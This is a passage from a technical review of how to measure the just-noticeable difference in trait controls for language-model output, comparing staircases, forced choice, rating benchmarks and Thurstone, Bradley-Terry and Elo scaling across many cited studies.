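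Many trait controls also can't produce the small differences a staircase needs. If the formality control accepts only whole numbers, the smallest possible difference is 1. The threshold for two-down-one-up is still 1.3, so the staircase can go far above the threshold but only slightly below it. Over a long run its reversals would average about 1.9, an overestimate of almost 50%. Lilljebjörn and colleagues had the same problem, because at least one driver could usually detect their smallest difference, which was 4%.

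An experimenter could write "formality 6.5" in a prompt, but would first have to check that the resulting emails fall between those for 6 and 7 in formality. Adverbs are harder to use with a staircase, because there is no numerical distance between "somewhat" and "very" to adjust. For both adverbs and whole numbers, it is better to test each pair of neighbouring levels many times and report the accuracy for each pair. If the judge orders every neighbouring pair correctly more than 75% of the time, the experimenter can say only that the JND is smaller than one level.

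Finally, the model has to stay the same throughout the test, and companies sometimes update a model without changing its name. A staircase can follow gradual changes in a listener, which Levitt considers one of its most useful features, but an average taken across a model update describes neither version. With fixed levels in random order, an update affects the results at every level about equally. A staircase starts with large differences and moves to small ones, so the effect of an update could be mistaken for an effect of the difference's size. Using a dated version of the model, where the company offers one, avoids this problem, and repeating a few early comparisons at the end can reveal a change.

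### Choosing between fixed levels and a staircase

Adaptive methods became popular partly because people get tired. A listener might manage a hundred careful judgments in a session, so it makes sense to avoid uninformative ones. Fatigue isn't a limit with a model, and an experimenter can generate and judge thousands of pairs in parallel.

In simulations by Chopin and colleagues, adaptive methods worked better when trials were scarce. At 120 trials, Psi-marginal was 3.6 times as precise as fixed levels. If random error shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, fixed levels would need about 13 times as many trials, or roughly 1,600, to match that precision. That many trials would be demanding for a person but easy to run on a model. Fixed levels also had a larger bias, but Chopin and colleagues note that fitting the lapse rate, instead of assuming one, would have reduced it.

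For a forced choice between two settings, testing at a larger difference is more efficient than running a staircase close to the threshold. If the judge has no preference for either position, accuracy at zero difference must be 50%, so only the slope of the psychometric function is unknown. Levitt shows that in that case the best place to test is 1.57 standard deviations from the midpoint. On the formality control, that is a difference of 3.7 units, where the judge is right 94% of the time.

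| How 500 comparisons are used | Standard error of the 1.6-unit JND |
|---|---|
| All at 1.3 units, where two-down-one-up settles | 0.17 |
| 100 each at 0.5, 1, 2, 3 and 4 units | 0.12 |
| All at 3.7 units | 0.09 |

These figures assume that formality rises in a straight line and that the judge never lapses. If lapses limit accuracy to 95% and the experimenter ignores them, testing only at 3.7 units overestimates the JND by 24%, compared with 12% at 1.3 units. Testing only at 3.7 units would also not reveal whether the curve had a different shape. Spreading the comparisons over five differences is slightly less precise but lets the experimenter check the shape.

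Speed is a weaker reason to use fixed levels. Each comparison in a staircase has to wait for the previous answer, but if generating and judging a pair takes 20 seconds, 90 comparisons take only half an hour. Staircases at different base settings can also run at the same time.

Cost matters more, especially with human judges. If reading two emails and choosing one takes a minute, 500 comparisons take more than eight hours of paid reading for a single base setting, while a 90-comparison staircase takes an hour and a half. The staircase is less precise, but the experimenter doesn't need to know in advance which differences are worth testing. With a model as judge, a short staircase could find the approximate threshold, and a larger set of fixed levels around and above it could then measure the curve. With human judges, a Bayesian method is probably a better use of the budget from the start.

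### The nearest existing experiments

No published study appears to run a staircase on the intensity of a trait in generated text. The closest work measures thresholds for what models perceive or can do.

Testing AI systems this way predates chatbots. Liang and Acuna (2019), in *Artificial mental phenomena*, used a forced-choice task to look for gender bias in word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers. They blended the numbers for a female word and a male word in varying proportions, combined the blend with an occupation such as "electrician", and used a simple scoring rule to choose between the two genders. If the choice switched at a blend other than half and half, the occupation carried a bias. They defined the JND as the change in the blend that moved the share of one answer from 25% to 75%. Their method reproduced biases that earlier researchers had found.

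The blend could vary as smoothly as a steering strength, but measuring the JND would run into the same problem as with deterministic text generation. For any one occupation and pair of words, the scoring rule always gives the same answer at a given blend, so the choice switches abruptly at a single point. Only pooling results from different words can produce a gradual curve, and its slope then reflects how much those words differ.

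In *Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models that accept both images and text. They made over 489,000 altered images from about 21,600 originals, in most cases with 50 levels of distortion. Starting with the smallest change, they asked each model whether there was a noticeable difference and raised the level until it answered yes. They then checked that it kept answering yes at the next two levels. This resembles the older *method of limits*, which moves in one direction until the answer changes. For blur, GPT-4o's average threshold was level 1.25, compared with 1.24 for people. For contrast, it was 14.96, compared with 3.42 for people.

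These thresholds depend partly on each model's criterion for reporting a difference, because the procedure never compares identical images and so can't measure false alarms. In a preliminary test of contrast, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model reported a difference 75% of the time even for changes too small for people to see. Several other models gave invalid answers more than 80% of the time, which raised their thresholds regardless of how well they could detect differences. A forced choice, such as asking which of two images has more contrast, would have removed much of the criterion's effect.

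*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) comes closer to running a staircase on a model's output. Its method, Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, looks for tasks that a model passes about half the time, such as refusing a harmful request or sticking to a correct answer when the user objects. A 50% target suits these tasks because a model that fails completely scores close to zero. Task difficulty can't be set directly, so a search program makes tasks harder by adding elements such as role-play or length limits, and favours combinations with a pass rate near 50%.

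To put tasks and models on one scale, Wang and colleagues use the Rasch model from educational testing:

$$P(\text{pass}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \beta)}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's ability and $\beta$ is the task's difficulty. They estimated the difficulties by giving each task to nine reference models 40 times, with random word choice so that repeated attempts could differ. A new model then takes an adaptive test, in which each answer helps determine the next task.

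The researchers also compared the adaptive estimates with estimates from the full set of tasks, a kind of check that a trait staircase would need too. For new models within the range of the nine reference models, the average gap was between 0.13 and 0.24 on the ability scale, depending on the type of task. A gap of 0.24 changes a 50% pass rate to about 56%. For models outside that range, the gap reached 0.74 on refusing harmful requests, which would change a 50% pass rate to 68%, and the researchers had to generate new tasks to place those models properly. The adaptive test was least accurate where few existing tasks were near the model's level.

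## What graded rating benchmarks measure

Benchmarks for trait control usually rely on ratings instead of paired comparisons. Researchers request a level, such as "formality 5 out of 7", have a model write the text, and ask a judge to rate it on a scale of 5, 7 or 10 points. They then compare the ratings with the requested levels. *Error* is the distance between a rating and the requested level. *Slope* is how many points the average rating rises for each extra level requested. *Correlation* measures how closely the order of the ratings follows the order of the levels.

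None of these is a measure of resolution. The erratic control described at the start has a slope of exactly 1, but emails from neighbouring levels often come out in the wrong order.

### Nine levels of personality

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) developed an early graded scale in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*. They wrote prompts for nine levels of each Big Five personality trait by combining 104 adjectives, such as "silent" and "talkative", with qualifiers such as "a bit" and "extremely". They then scored the model with a 300-item personality questionnaire, repeating this with 50 short biographies in the prompt to create variation. In 11 of the 12 models they tested, the average rank correlation between the requested level and the questionnaire score was at least 0.80.

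Even a correlation of 0.80 is compatible with coarse control, because a correlation across the whole scale depends mostly on the widely separated levels, which are easy to tell apart. Suppose scores rise in a straight line across nine levels and scatter evenly around it. At a correlation of 0.80, neighbouring levels then come out in the right order only about 64% of the time, and the JND is nearly two levels. The correlation has to be about 0.93 for neighbouring levels to come out in the right order 75% of the time.

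### Hitting a target score

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Attribute Intensity Control in Large Language Models via Targeted Representation Editing*, aimed for an exact score. They trained a small network, $V$, to read a model's activations partway through a response and predict the score the finished response would get. If the prediction differs from the target $\tau$, their method adjusts the activations $h$ to reduce the gap:

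$$h \leftarrow h - \alpha \nabla_h \left(V(h) - \tau\right)^2$$

The push shrinks as the prediction approaches the target, whereas an ordinary steering vector pushes equally hard throughout.

The paper gives the formality of an email as an example of why such control matters, but its experiments use other attributes. General responses are scored from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and there are five more attributes for code. A response succeeds only if all five scores match the target. In the main tests, the method succeeded on 7% to 31% of the responses that missed the target without any control. Putting the target scores in the prompt succeeded on 2% to 9%.

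These rates look low partly because five scores have to match at once. If each attribute matched independently and equally often, a joint rate of 31% would require 79% on each attribute, and a joint rate of 7% would require 58%. The method sometimes barely changed the average distance from the target, summed over the five attributes. For Llama 3.2 3B with target scores of 4, 4, 4, 2 and 2, the distance was 2.19 without the method and 2.16 with it. For code with a target of 2 on every attribute, the distance fell from 2.95 to 1.95.

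Both measures combine calibration with noise, so neither gives the resolution. The general-response tests included two targets that differ by one point on helpfulness, correctness and coherence. Comparing responses written for one target with those written for the other would have tested resolution directly, but the main results give only how far each set was from its own target.

### Numeric prompts against sliders

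Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation*, built an interface that turns phrases in a prompt, such as "funny" or "formal", into sliders. Before each word, the system calculates how the phrase $a$ changes the probability of every possible next word $w$, then multiplies that change by the slider's value:

$$\log p_\lambda(w) = \log p(w \mid \text{no } a) + \lambda\left[\log p(w \mid a) - \log p(w \mid \text{no } a)\right]$$

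At $\lambda = 0$ the phrase has no effect, at 1 it has its normal effect, and higher values exaggerate it. The researchers call this steering, but it changes word probabilities rather than adding a vector to the activations.

Steering was compared with numeric prompts such as "formality: 2/7" on Qwen3 8B, across 35 attributes. For steering, the seven levels were spaced evenly over $\lambda$ from −10 to 10. A language model rated how strongly each text showed the attribute, from 1 to 7. The table gives the slopes, in rating points per level.

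| Attributes controlled at once | Numeric prompt | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| Two | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| Three | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| All tests together | 0.31 | 0.58 |

Over the full scale, the overall slopes amount to a rise of about 1.8 points for numeric prompts and 3.5 for steering, out of a possible 6. Steering had the steeper slope on 30 of the 35 attributes. The gain was largest for "tense", where the slope rose from 0.10 with numeric prompts to 0.99 with steering. The five exceptions included two of the tones that chatbot users are most likely to want to adjust, warmth (where the slope fell from 0.40 to 0.25) and friendliness (from 0.34 to 0.10).

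A steeper slope means finer resolution only if the noise doesn't grow with it. The paper doesn't report the noise, but the confidence intervals around the slopes suggest that, with one attribute at a time, the ratings scatter around the fitted line with a standard deviation of roughly 1.8 points under both methods. The JND is then about 2.4 levels for steering and 3.9 for numeric prompts, so the seven-level scale would contain about 2.5 distinguishable steps with steering and 1.5 with numeric prompts.

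These counts are probably too low for someone adjusting one slider on one request, because the scatter includes differences between requests and between attributes. It probably includes little or no generation noise, since the reported settings would normally make the model choose the most probable word every time. The scatter was about the same for both methods, though, so the steeper slope probably reflects finer control.

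The published slopes don't show whether anyone can tell 1.5 from 2 on the slider that users received. Ratings stopped rising at a $\lambda$ of about 3.3, so the researchers limited the slider to values from 0 to 3, in steps of 0.5. Neighbouring levels in the test were 3.3 apart, so all seven slider positions fit between two of them.

In a study with 12 users, participants tried to reproduce target texts. They met an average of 3.61 out of four requirements with the sliders and other controls, compared with 3.31 by prompting alone. But the raters scored each requirement, such as a formal tone, only as met or not met, so this study doesn't show how finely the controls can set tone or style either.

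### Exact wording is a different kind of precision

In their benchmark, SteerEval, Xu and colleagues grade how specific an instruction is, from a general idea such as autonomy to an exact word such as "self-authored". Their results show why it is important to distinguish specificity from resolution. The table gives average scores, from 0 to 4, for expressing personality concepts with Gemma 2 9B.

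| Level | Prompt without examples | Difference-of-averages steering vector | Trained steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to express | 2.57 | 3.16 | 3.15 |
| How to express it | 3.02 | 3.17 | 3.63 |
| Exact words | 2.87 | 0.05 | 2.34 |

The difference-of-averages vector did better than the prompt when the target was a general idea and failed almost completely when the target was a particular word. Xu and colleagues chose one steering strength for each concept and used it for the final test, so these scores don't compare one strength with another, and we can't conclude from them that steering vectors give only coarse control. The vector that couldn't insert "self-authored" might still produce many distinguishable degrees of autonomy.

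### The case against ratings

We can use the straight-line formality control to test the three premises of the argument that ratings can't establish fine resolution. The control's emails average 56 points of formality at setting 6, 62 at setting 7 and 68 at setting 8, with a standard deviation of 10. Suppose a judge rates them from 1 to 5, with each category covering 20 points, so that emails between 60 and 80 get a 4.

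Rating categories can hide differences between settings, especially when a control is very consistent. If the standard deviation were 1 instead of 10, a judge comparing emails from settings 7 and 8 would almost always order them correctly, but about 98% of the emails from setting 7 and all the emails from setting 8 would get a rating of 4.

The gaps between rating categories may also be unequal, but slopes and averages treat them as equal. A judge might give a 5 only to emails that score above 90. The average rating would then rise by 0.87 between settings 4 and 7 but by only 0.57 between settings 7 and 10, although formality rises by 18 points both times. The control would appear to level off only because of how the judge uses the scale. Forced choice avoids this problem because the judge only has to decide which email is more formal.

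Average ratings hide how much the ratings for two settings overlap. With the original judge and a standard deviation of 10, emails from setting 6 get an average rating of 3.3 and emails from setting 7 get 3.6. But if someone draws one email from each setting, the email from setting 7 has the higher rating only 41% of the time. The ratings tie 43% of the time, and the email from setting 6 has the higher rating the remaining 16% of the time.

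All three premises are true of this example, so average ratings alone can't establish the JND for single replies. But the experimenter starts with a rating for each email, and these ratings contain much more information than their averages.

### What individual ratings can recover

Averaging many ratings can reveal a difference much smaller than one category. Moving from setting 6 to setting 7 raises formality by less than a third of a category, but the emails vary, so some cross the boundary between 3 and 4. With 100 emails at each setting, the average ratings differ by 0.3, with a standard error of about 0.08, so the experimenter would almost certainly detect a difference, but only in the average.

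An *ordinal model* can estimate the overlap without assuming equal gaps between categories. It treats each rating as the result of comparing an underlying intensity with a set of boundaries, and it estimates the boundaries from the data:

$$P(\text{rating} > k \mid x) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m(x) - c_k}{s}\right)$$

Here $m(x)$ is the average intensity at setting $x$, $s$ is the standard deviation of intensity, and $c_k$ is the boundary above category $k$. In the example, 34% of emails from setting 6 and 58% of emails from setting 7 get a rating above 3. The function $z$ converts these percentages to −0.4 and 0.2. Their difference, d′, is 0.6, which corresponds to 66% accuracy in a forced choice, the same as for the scores before the judge sorted them into categories. Comparing the ratings directly and guessing on ties gives 63%.

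An experimenter who has rated 100 emails at each of 11 settings can also use the same ratings to estimate d′ for any pair of settings, whereas a forced-choice experiment directly tests only the pairs that the judge saw.

An ordinal model assumes that the intensities form roughly a bell curve and that the judge keeps the boundaries between ratings in the same place from one email to the next. To predict forced-choice accuracy, the experimenter must also assume that a judge who sees one email at a time is as noisy as one who sees two together. No model can recover a difference if every email gets the same rating, as almost happens with the very consistent control.

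Another reply is that ratings measure things thresholds leave out. Suppose two formality controls each have six distinguishable steps, but one runs from slang to ordinary office prose and the other from office prose to legal language. Forced choices within each control would give the same count for both. Ratings on a common scale would show that the controls cover different ranges. They would also show whether "7 out of 10" produces an email that readers would rate a 7.

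The argument against ratings therefore applies more to how most of these benchmarks report their results than to ratings themselves. If researchers published the rating of every output, with several outputs per request at each setting, others could estimate the resolution from those ratings.

### Identical scores at three steering strengths

When a rating stays the same, either the text hasn't changed or the scale hasn't registered the change. Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Axis*, give enough detail to examine a real case. They built a steering vector from the difference between two sets of social roles. One set covers individuals and small groups, such as a worried parent, and the other covers institutions and nations, such as a central bank governor. Steering towards the institutional set should make a model answer a question about rising rents by discussing housing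 policy instead of suggesting a roommate.

In one test, they gave Qwen3 8B 12 prompts that allow a personal or local answer, at steering strengths of −4, 0 and +4. Two model judges, one from OpenAI and one from Google, scored the answers from 1 (personal) to 5 (institutional). The paper lists every score, and the scores fall into three patterns.

| Scores from −4 to 0 to +4 | OpenAI judge | Google judge |
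|---|---|---|
| The same at all three strengths | 7 prompts | 3 prompts |
| Rising, with no fall | 5 prompts | 8 prompts |
| Falling, then rising | 0 prompts | 1 prompt |

Steering probably changed the text on at least some of the seven prompts, out of 12, where the OpenAI judge's scores showed no effect. The Google judge's score rose with steering strength on five of those seven and fell on none. If those five changes were random and equally likely to go up or down, all five would go up only about 3% of the time.

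The two judges also used the scale differently. The OpenAI judge never gave a Qwen answer a 1, while the Google judge gave a 1 to seven of the 12 answers at a strength of −4. The OpenAI judge may therefore have given a 2 to both very personal and fairly personal answers. For two prompts, both judges gave the same score at all three strengths. The ratings can't show whether those answers were equally personal or differed too little to change the score.

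Qin and colleagues also ran a forced-choice test in which three people compared two answers, one steered at −4 and the other at +4, and picked the more institutional one. On prompts of this kind, they picked the +4 answer in 75% of judgments (confidence interval 64% to 84%). The full range of strengths is therefore worth about one JND for Qwen. Steering did change the answers, but this range leaves little room for finer adjustment.

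The scale's ceiling caused a separate problem on 40 general questions about social policy. Qwen's unsteered answers already averaged 4.90 out of 5, so steering upwards could raise the average by at most 0.1. Changing the steering from −4 to +4 raised the average only from 4.82 to 4.98, but people still picked the +4 answer as more institutional 64% of the time.

### Questionnaires that the model answers itself

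Some benchmarks use the model's descriptions of itself instead of ratings of text it generates, as Serapio-García and colleagues did with their nine levels. *SAC* (Chittem, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) extended this approach to 16 traits, including warmth, dutifulness and distrust, and defined intensity by five factors: how often a behaviour occurs, how deep the feeling behind it is, how easily it is triggered, how much effort it takes, and how willing the person is to do it. A typical question is "How often do you cheer people up?", which the model answers with a number from 1 to 5.

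The prompt sets the trait to a level from 1 to 5 and lists adjectives for every level. For warmth, level 1 includes "mildly warm" and level 5 "extremely warm". Three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, each answered 11,520 questions. At level 1, trait scores were well below the model's normal score. They were close to it at level 3 and well above it at level 5. Chittem and colleagues describe this as smooth control along a continuous scale.

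The evidence for a continuous scale is thin because it covers only levels 1, 3 and 5. A model can also easily score well without changing how it writes. It reads in the prompt that its warmth is 5 on a scale of 1 to 5, then has to answer a question about its warmth with a number from 1 to 5. A model that copied the number from the prompt would produce perfectly ordered scores.

In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' questionnaire answers match what they tend to write. They gave eight open models two questionnaires about values and two about the Big Five traits. For 104 real questions and dilemmas, each with five possible replies, they then measured how likely each model was to produce each reply. Earlier research with 681 people had established which values and traits the replies expressed.

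For each model, Song and colleagues ranked the values and traits by each method and compared the rankings. The table gives the average correlations.

| Rankings compared | Values | Big Five traits |
|---|---|---|
| Longer and shorter questionnaire | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Longer questionnaire and likely replies | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Shorter questionnaire and likely replies | 0.28 | 0.11 |

Scores on the questionnaires correlated with each other but only weakly with the replies. One explanation is that the items make the trait they measure obvious, so a model can give a consistent, socially desirable answer. Rewording the items to make the trait less obvious made the answers less consistent. Among people, questionnaire answers did predict which replies they identified with, so the weak correlations don't arise just because questionnaires and replies measure unrelated things.

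Telling a model to answer as a person from a particular demographic group shifted its questionnaire answers in the way human data would predict, but Song and colleagues found no matching shift in the likely replies. This is the finding most relevant to trait control, because it shows that a prompt can change how a model describes itself without changing what it tends to write.

This doesn't show that the nine-level prompts fail, because Song and colleagues didn't ask for graded levels and measured the probability of ready-made replies instead of letting the models write freely. With only five traits to rank, the personality correlations for individual models are also very unstable, ranging from −0.80 to 0.90. Serapio-García and colleagues, however, found that their prompts also affected the social media posts that models wrote. A questionnaire may therefore indicate the direction of a change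 in the text, but an experimenter can't use its scores to count how many levels of warmth a reader could distinguish.

### Ratings and thresholds side by side

The figures in the table are for the straight-line formality control, which has 11 whole-number settings. The forced-choice and staircase figures cover one base setting, so measuring the JND at several base settings multiplies them by the number of settings.

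| Method | What it reveals | What it assumes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average ratings | Range, calibration and the general shape of the response | Equal gaps between categories, and a judge who uses them consistently | 1,100 ratings for 100 emails at each setting |
| Individual ratings with an ordinal model | Also d′ between any two settings, and so an estimate of the JND | A bell curve, fixed boundaries, and ratings spread over at least two categories | The same 1,100 ratings, plus the analysis |
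| Forced choice at fixed differences | The JND and the shape of the psychometric function, but not calibration | A judge whose answers depend on the emails and not only on their position | About 500 comparisons, each with two emails |
| Staircase | An approximate JND | Accuracy that rises with the difference, and a control that allows small changes | About 90 comparisons, each with two emails |
| Questionnaire answered by the model | How the model describes itself at each level | That the model writes the way it describes itself | No text to generate and no judge |

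## Turning pairwise comparisons into a scale of distinguishable steps

A judge who compares emails from many pairs of settings might pick the email from setting 6 over the one from setting 4 in 80% of comparisons. *Scaling* methods convert the percentages for all the pairs into positions on a line, where the distance between two settings reflects how reliably the judge can tell them apart. The number of distinguishable steps is the length of the line divided by the distance at which the judge picks one setting over the other in 75% of comparisons.

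### Thurstone's law of comparative judgment

The psychologist Louis Thurstone wanted to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting. His *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) starts from the fact that people judge the same pair differently on different occasions. Without that inconsistency, there would be no just-noticeable difference (JND) to measure.

Thurstone assumed that each look at a specimen produces an impression, that impressions of specimen 1 vary around its scale value $S_1$ with standard deviation $\sigma_1$, and that the stronger impression wins the comparison. This gives

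$$S_1 - S_2 = z(p_{12})\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2r\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

where $p_{12}$ is the proportion of comparisons that specimen 1 wins and $r$ is the correlation between the two impressions. A judge in a generous mood might rate both specimens higher, which makes $r$ positive. If one very fine specimen makes the other look worse, $r$ is negative.

With a different $r$ for every pair, there would always be more unknowns than observations. Thurstone therefore described five cases with increasingly strong assumptions. In the simplest, Case V, the impressions are uncorrelated and equally variable, and their standard deviation is the unit:

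$$S_1 - S_2 = \sqrt{2}\,z(p_{12})$$

This is the forced-choice formula for d′, so a win rate of 75% again corresponds to a distance of 0.954. The distances on the straight-line formality control are as follows.

| Settings compared | Higher setting wins | Distance in JNDs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 6 | 80.2% | 1.26 |
| 6 and 8 | 80.2% | 1.26 |
| 4 and 8 | 95.5% | 2.52 |

The two short distances add up to the long one, as they should if the settings lie on a line. If setting 8 had beaten setting 4 only 85% of the time, the long distance would be 1.54 JNDs and no set of positions would fit all three results. A ranking can't fail this test because it gives only the order of the settings, not the distances between them.

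Steps of equal size in JNDs can be unequal in formality, as they are on the control whose noise grows with the setting. Thurstone made the same point in *Equally Often Noticed Differences* about handwriting specimens, some of which are harder to judge than others.

### Bradley-Terry and Elo

Most work on language models uses a close relative of Thurstone's model. The Bradley-Terry model gives each item a positive strength $\pi$, and item $i$ beats item $j$ with probability

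$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j}$$

An item's position on the scale is the logarithm of its strength. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) describes using the model to place texts on a scale, for example by how negative a political advertisement is. Public leaderboards that rank chatbots also use the model, through LMArena's software package *Arena-Rank*.

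Elo ratings, which come from chess, express the same model in different units. If item $i$ is rated $D$ points above item $j$, then

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

For a win rate of 75%, $10^{D/400}$ must equal 3, so

$$D = 400\log_{10}3 \approx 191$$

One JND is therefore 191 Elo points, and each further JND triples the odds of a correct answer.

| Distance in JNDs | Elo points | Correct under Elo | Correct under Thurstone's Case V |
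|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95 | 63% | 63% |
| 1 | 191 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 382 | 90% | 91% |
| 3 | 573 | 96% | 98% |
| 4 | 763 | 98.8% | 99.7% |

The two models nearly agree for close pairs and drift apart for distant ones. An experimenter who mostly compares neighbouring settings can use either.

What a distance on the scale means depends on whether the scale places settings or individual texts. *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style* (2025) had a model write abstracts of the same research in different personas, and a model judge picked the one with the stronger or more sensational claims. The scale gave a position to each persona, effectively a setting. The judge's choices already reflected variation between abstracts written in the same persona, so 75% on this scale means the same as 75% in a forced choice between settings. When the scale rates individual texts,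 a rating difference reflects only how well the judge can order those two texts, and the experimenter has to account separately for variation between texts generated at the same setting.

### How many steps fit into ten levels of anger

Zhou and colleagues rated individual texts in their 2024 benchmark, which covers anger, happiness, formality, understandability and conciseness, with 300 requests for each. For every trait except conciseness, GPT-4 compared pairs of responses and an Elo algorithm turned its choices into ratings. To save comparisons, they first rated a library of 300 texts carefully, then compared each new response with library texts of similar rating. In a simulation, this method took as little as a third of the comparisons that other methods needed.

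They also checked the ratings against people. Annotators saw pairs of texts with known rating differences, and the share who picked the higher-rated text closely followed the Elo formula over a wide range. A difference of 191 points on this scale is therefore roughly a JND for human readers too. The match was worse when GPT-3.5 judged the pairs.

To illustrate the anger scale, Zhou and colleagues sorted short texts into ten bins, each 140 points wide. The bins' average ratings run from 860 to 2,134, about 142 points apart. "I'm quite upset about this" represents the sixth bin and "We're not on the same page" the seventh, which is supposed to be angrier. Under the Elo formula, a judge should order texts from neighbouring bins correctly about 69% of the time, so a reader might disagree about these two. The lowest and highest averages are 1,274 points apart, or 6.7 JNDs.

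The bins are slices of the rating scale and don't correspond to GPT-4's ten anger settings. Zhou and colleagues did not calculate a JND for those settings, but their other results allow a rough estimate. GPT-4's responses at a fixed anger setting had ratings with an average standard deviation of 1.03. Neither the paper nor the description of its code in ShangDataLab's *Smooth Control Evaluation Toolkit* gives the unit. It is almost certainly one level of the ten-level scale, because a standard deviation of 1.03 Elo points would mean that responses at the same setting were almost equally angry.

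One level is about 142 Elo points, so the spread is 146 points. A JND of 191 points implies judge noise with a standard deviation of 200 for each text. Adding the variances and applying the JND formula gives

$$\text{JND} = 0.954\sqrt{200^2 + 146^2} \approx 236 \text{ points}$$

and the range contains $1274/236 \approx 5.4$ JNDs. The ten settings therefore have room for about six levels that are a JND apart. A judge comparing single responses from neighbouring settings would order them correctly about 66% of the time.

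This estimate assumes bell-curve noise and ten settings whose averages are evenly spaced from the lowest bin to the highest. Uneven spacing would change the 66% but not the total, provided the order and the two ends stayed the same. The ends are less certain, because GPT-4's anger ratings missed their targets by 0.51 levels on average. If the ratings missed because they were compressed proportionally toward the middle, the settings covered only 80% of the range and the total drops to 4.3.

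The same calculation for other ways of controlling anger gives these figures.

| Control | Spread, in levels | Calibration error, in levels | Steps if the full range is covered | Steps if all the error is a shortened range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, phrases chosen for it | 1.03 | 0.51 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4, universal adverbs | 1.27 | 1.00 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama 2 13B, phrases chosen for it | 0.68 | 0.72 | 6.0 | 4.3 |
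| Llama 2 13B, steering | 1.13 | 1.32 | 5.2 | 2.5 |

Differences in spread hardly change the count, because judge noise is larger than the spread in every row. The count depends more on how much of the range each control reaches, which the published averages for each setting would show.

The spread includes differences between requests and errors in the ratings, so it is probably too high for someone comparing two replies to the same request. Even with no spread, judge noise would limit the count to 6.7 distinguishable steps, well short of the nine full steps between ten levels.

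### Why a perfect rank correlation isn't enough

If the average humour score rises from each of five requested levels to the next, the rank correlation between level and average is 1. Five averages in random order would do this only 1 time in 120, so the result is good evidence that requesting more humour raises the score.

Rank correlation is a very poor measure of the size of the steps. Suppose an experimenter tests the straight-line formality control at 4, 4.5, 5, 5.5 and 6, with 100 emails at each setting. Average scores at neighbouring settings are 3 points apart, and each average has a standard error of 1 point. All five averages will come out in the right order about 93% of the time, giving a perfect rank correlation. Yet a judge comparing single emails from neighbouring settings picks the more formal one only 58% of the time, and the five settings span 1.3 JNDs.

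### Judges whose choices go in circles

A scale puts every item on one line, but a judge may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested model judges on long answers to questions and found such cycles in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had judges including GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo compare answers from various chatbots. GPT-4-Turbo was inconsistent on 4% of triples when the three chatbots differed clearly in quality and on 8% when all three were close. GPT-3.5-Turbo was inconsistent on 21% to 23% of triples, however close the chatbots were.

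Some cycles are compatible with a perfectly good scale. Three items spaced one JND apart have win rates of 75%, 75% and 90%. If each comparison has its own independent noise, the judge's choices will form a cycle in 11% of triples:

$$0.75 \times 0.75 \times 0.10 + 0.25 \times 0.25 \times 0.90 \approx 0.11$$

A judge that guesses on every pair produces cycles 25% of the time, not far above the rate for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Xu, Ruis and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5-Turbo couldn't tell the answers apart and relied on biases instead. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) describes a long-established way to measure a judge's reliability by counting cycles, but the count is hard to interpret without knowing how close the items are.

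A judge's preference for one position also produces cycles. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) had four model judges compare news summaries in both orders. Among triples where the judge picked the same winner in both orders for all three pairs, at most 1.7% were cyclic. However, only 117 to 365 of the 800 triples passed this filter, depending on the judge and prompt layout. The filter also tends to remove the close pairs on which a noisy judge would produce cycles.

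Repeated comparisons allow a stricter test. Suppose A beats B at least half the time, and B beats C at least half the time. If all three lie on a single scale with equal noise, A should beat C at a rate at least as high as the larger of those two rates. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) applied this test to seven open models, which chose the funnier joke, the more populous city, the isotope with the longer half-life, or the person a runaway car should sacrifice. The models broke the rule more than noise could explain in nearly every combination of model and task, even after the researchers controlled for prompt wording and position.

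Unequal noise can break the rule too. In another of Thurstone's examples, two specimens have the same quality but one is much harder to judge. Judges prefer the clear one to a poorer specimen 90% to 95% of the time, but the ambiguous one only 70% to 80% of the time. So a failed test rules out Case V but not a single scale. Unequal noise can't explain every violation, though. One model's choices formed a cycle. It chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

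Chawla and colleagues often predicted new choices better with a mixture of several scales than with one, as if the model switched between different orderings. A single scale was enough in some cases, including Gemma 3 12B's choices between jokes. None of the tasks involved how strongly a text shows a trait, but a single scale could also be inadequate for a judge of formality that sometimes went by vocabulary and sometimes by how polite the greeting was. The experimenter can test for this by checking whether distances add up, as in the example with settings 4, 6 and 8.

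### Unanimous choices and sharper judges

Scaling works only if the judge makes some mistakes. With 30 comparisons per pair of settings, going from 15 correct answers to 16 raises the estimated distance by 0.12 JNDs, while going from 28 to 29 raises it by 0.5. If all 30 are correct, the formula gives an infinite distance. A judge would get all 30 right about half the time if the true distance were three JNDs, and nearly always if it were six or ten, so a perfect score hardly narrows down the true distance.

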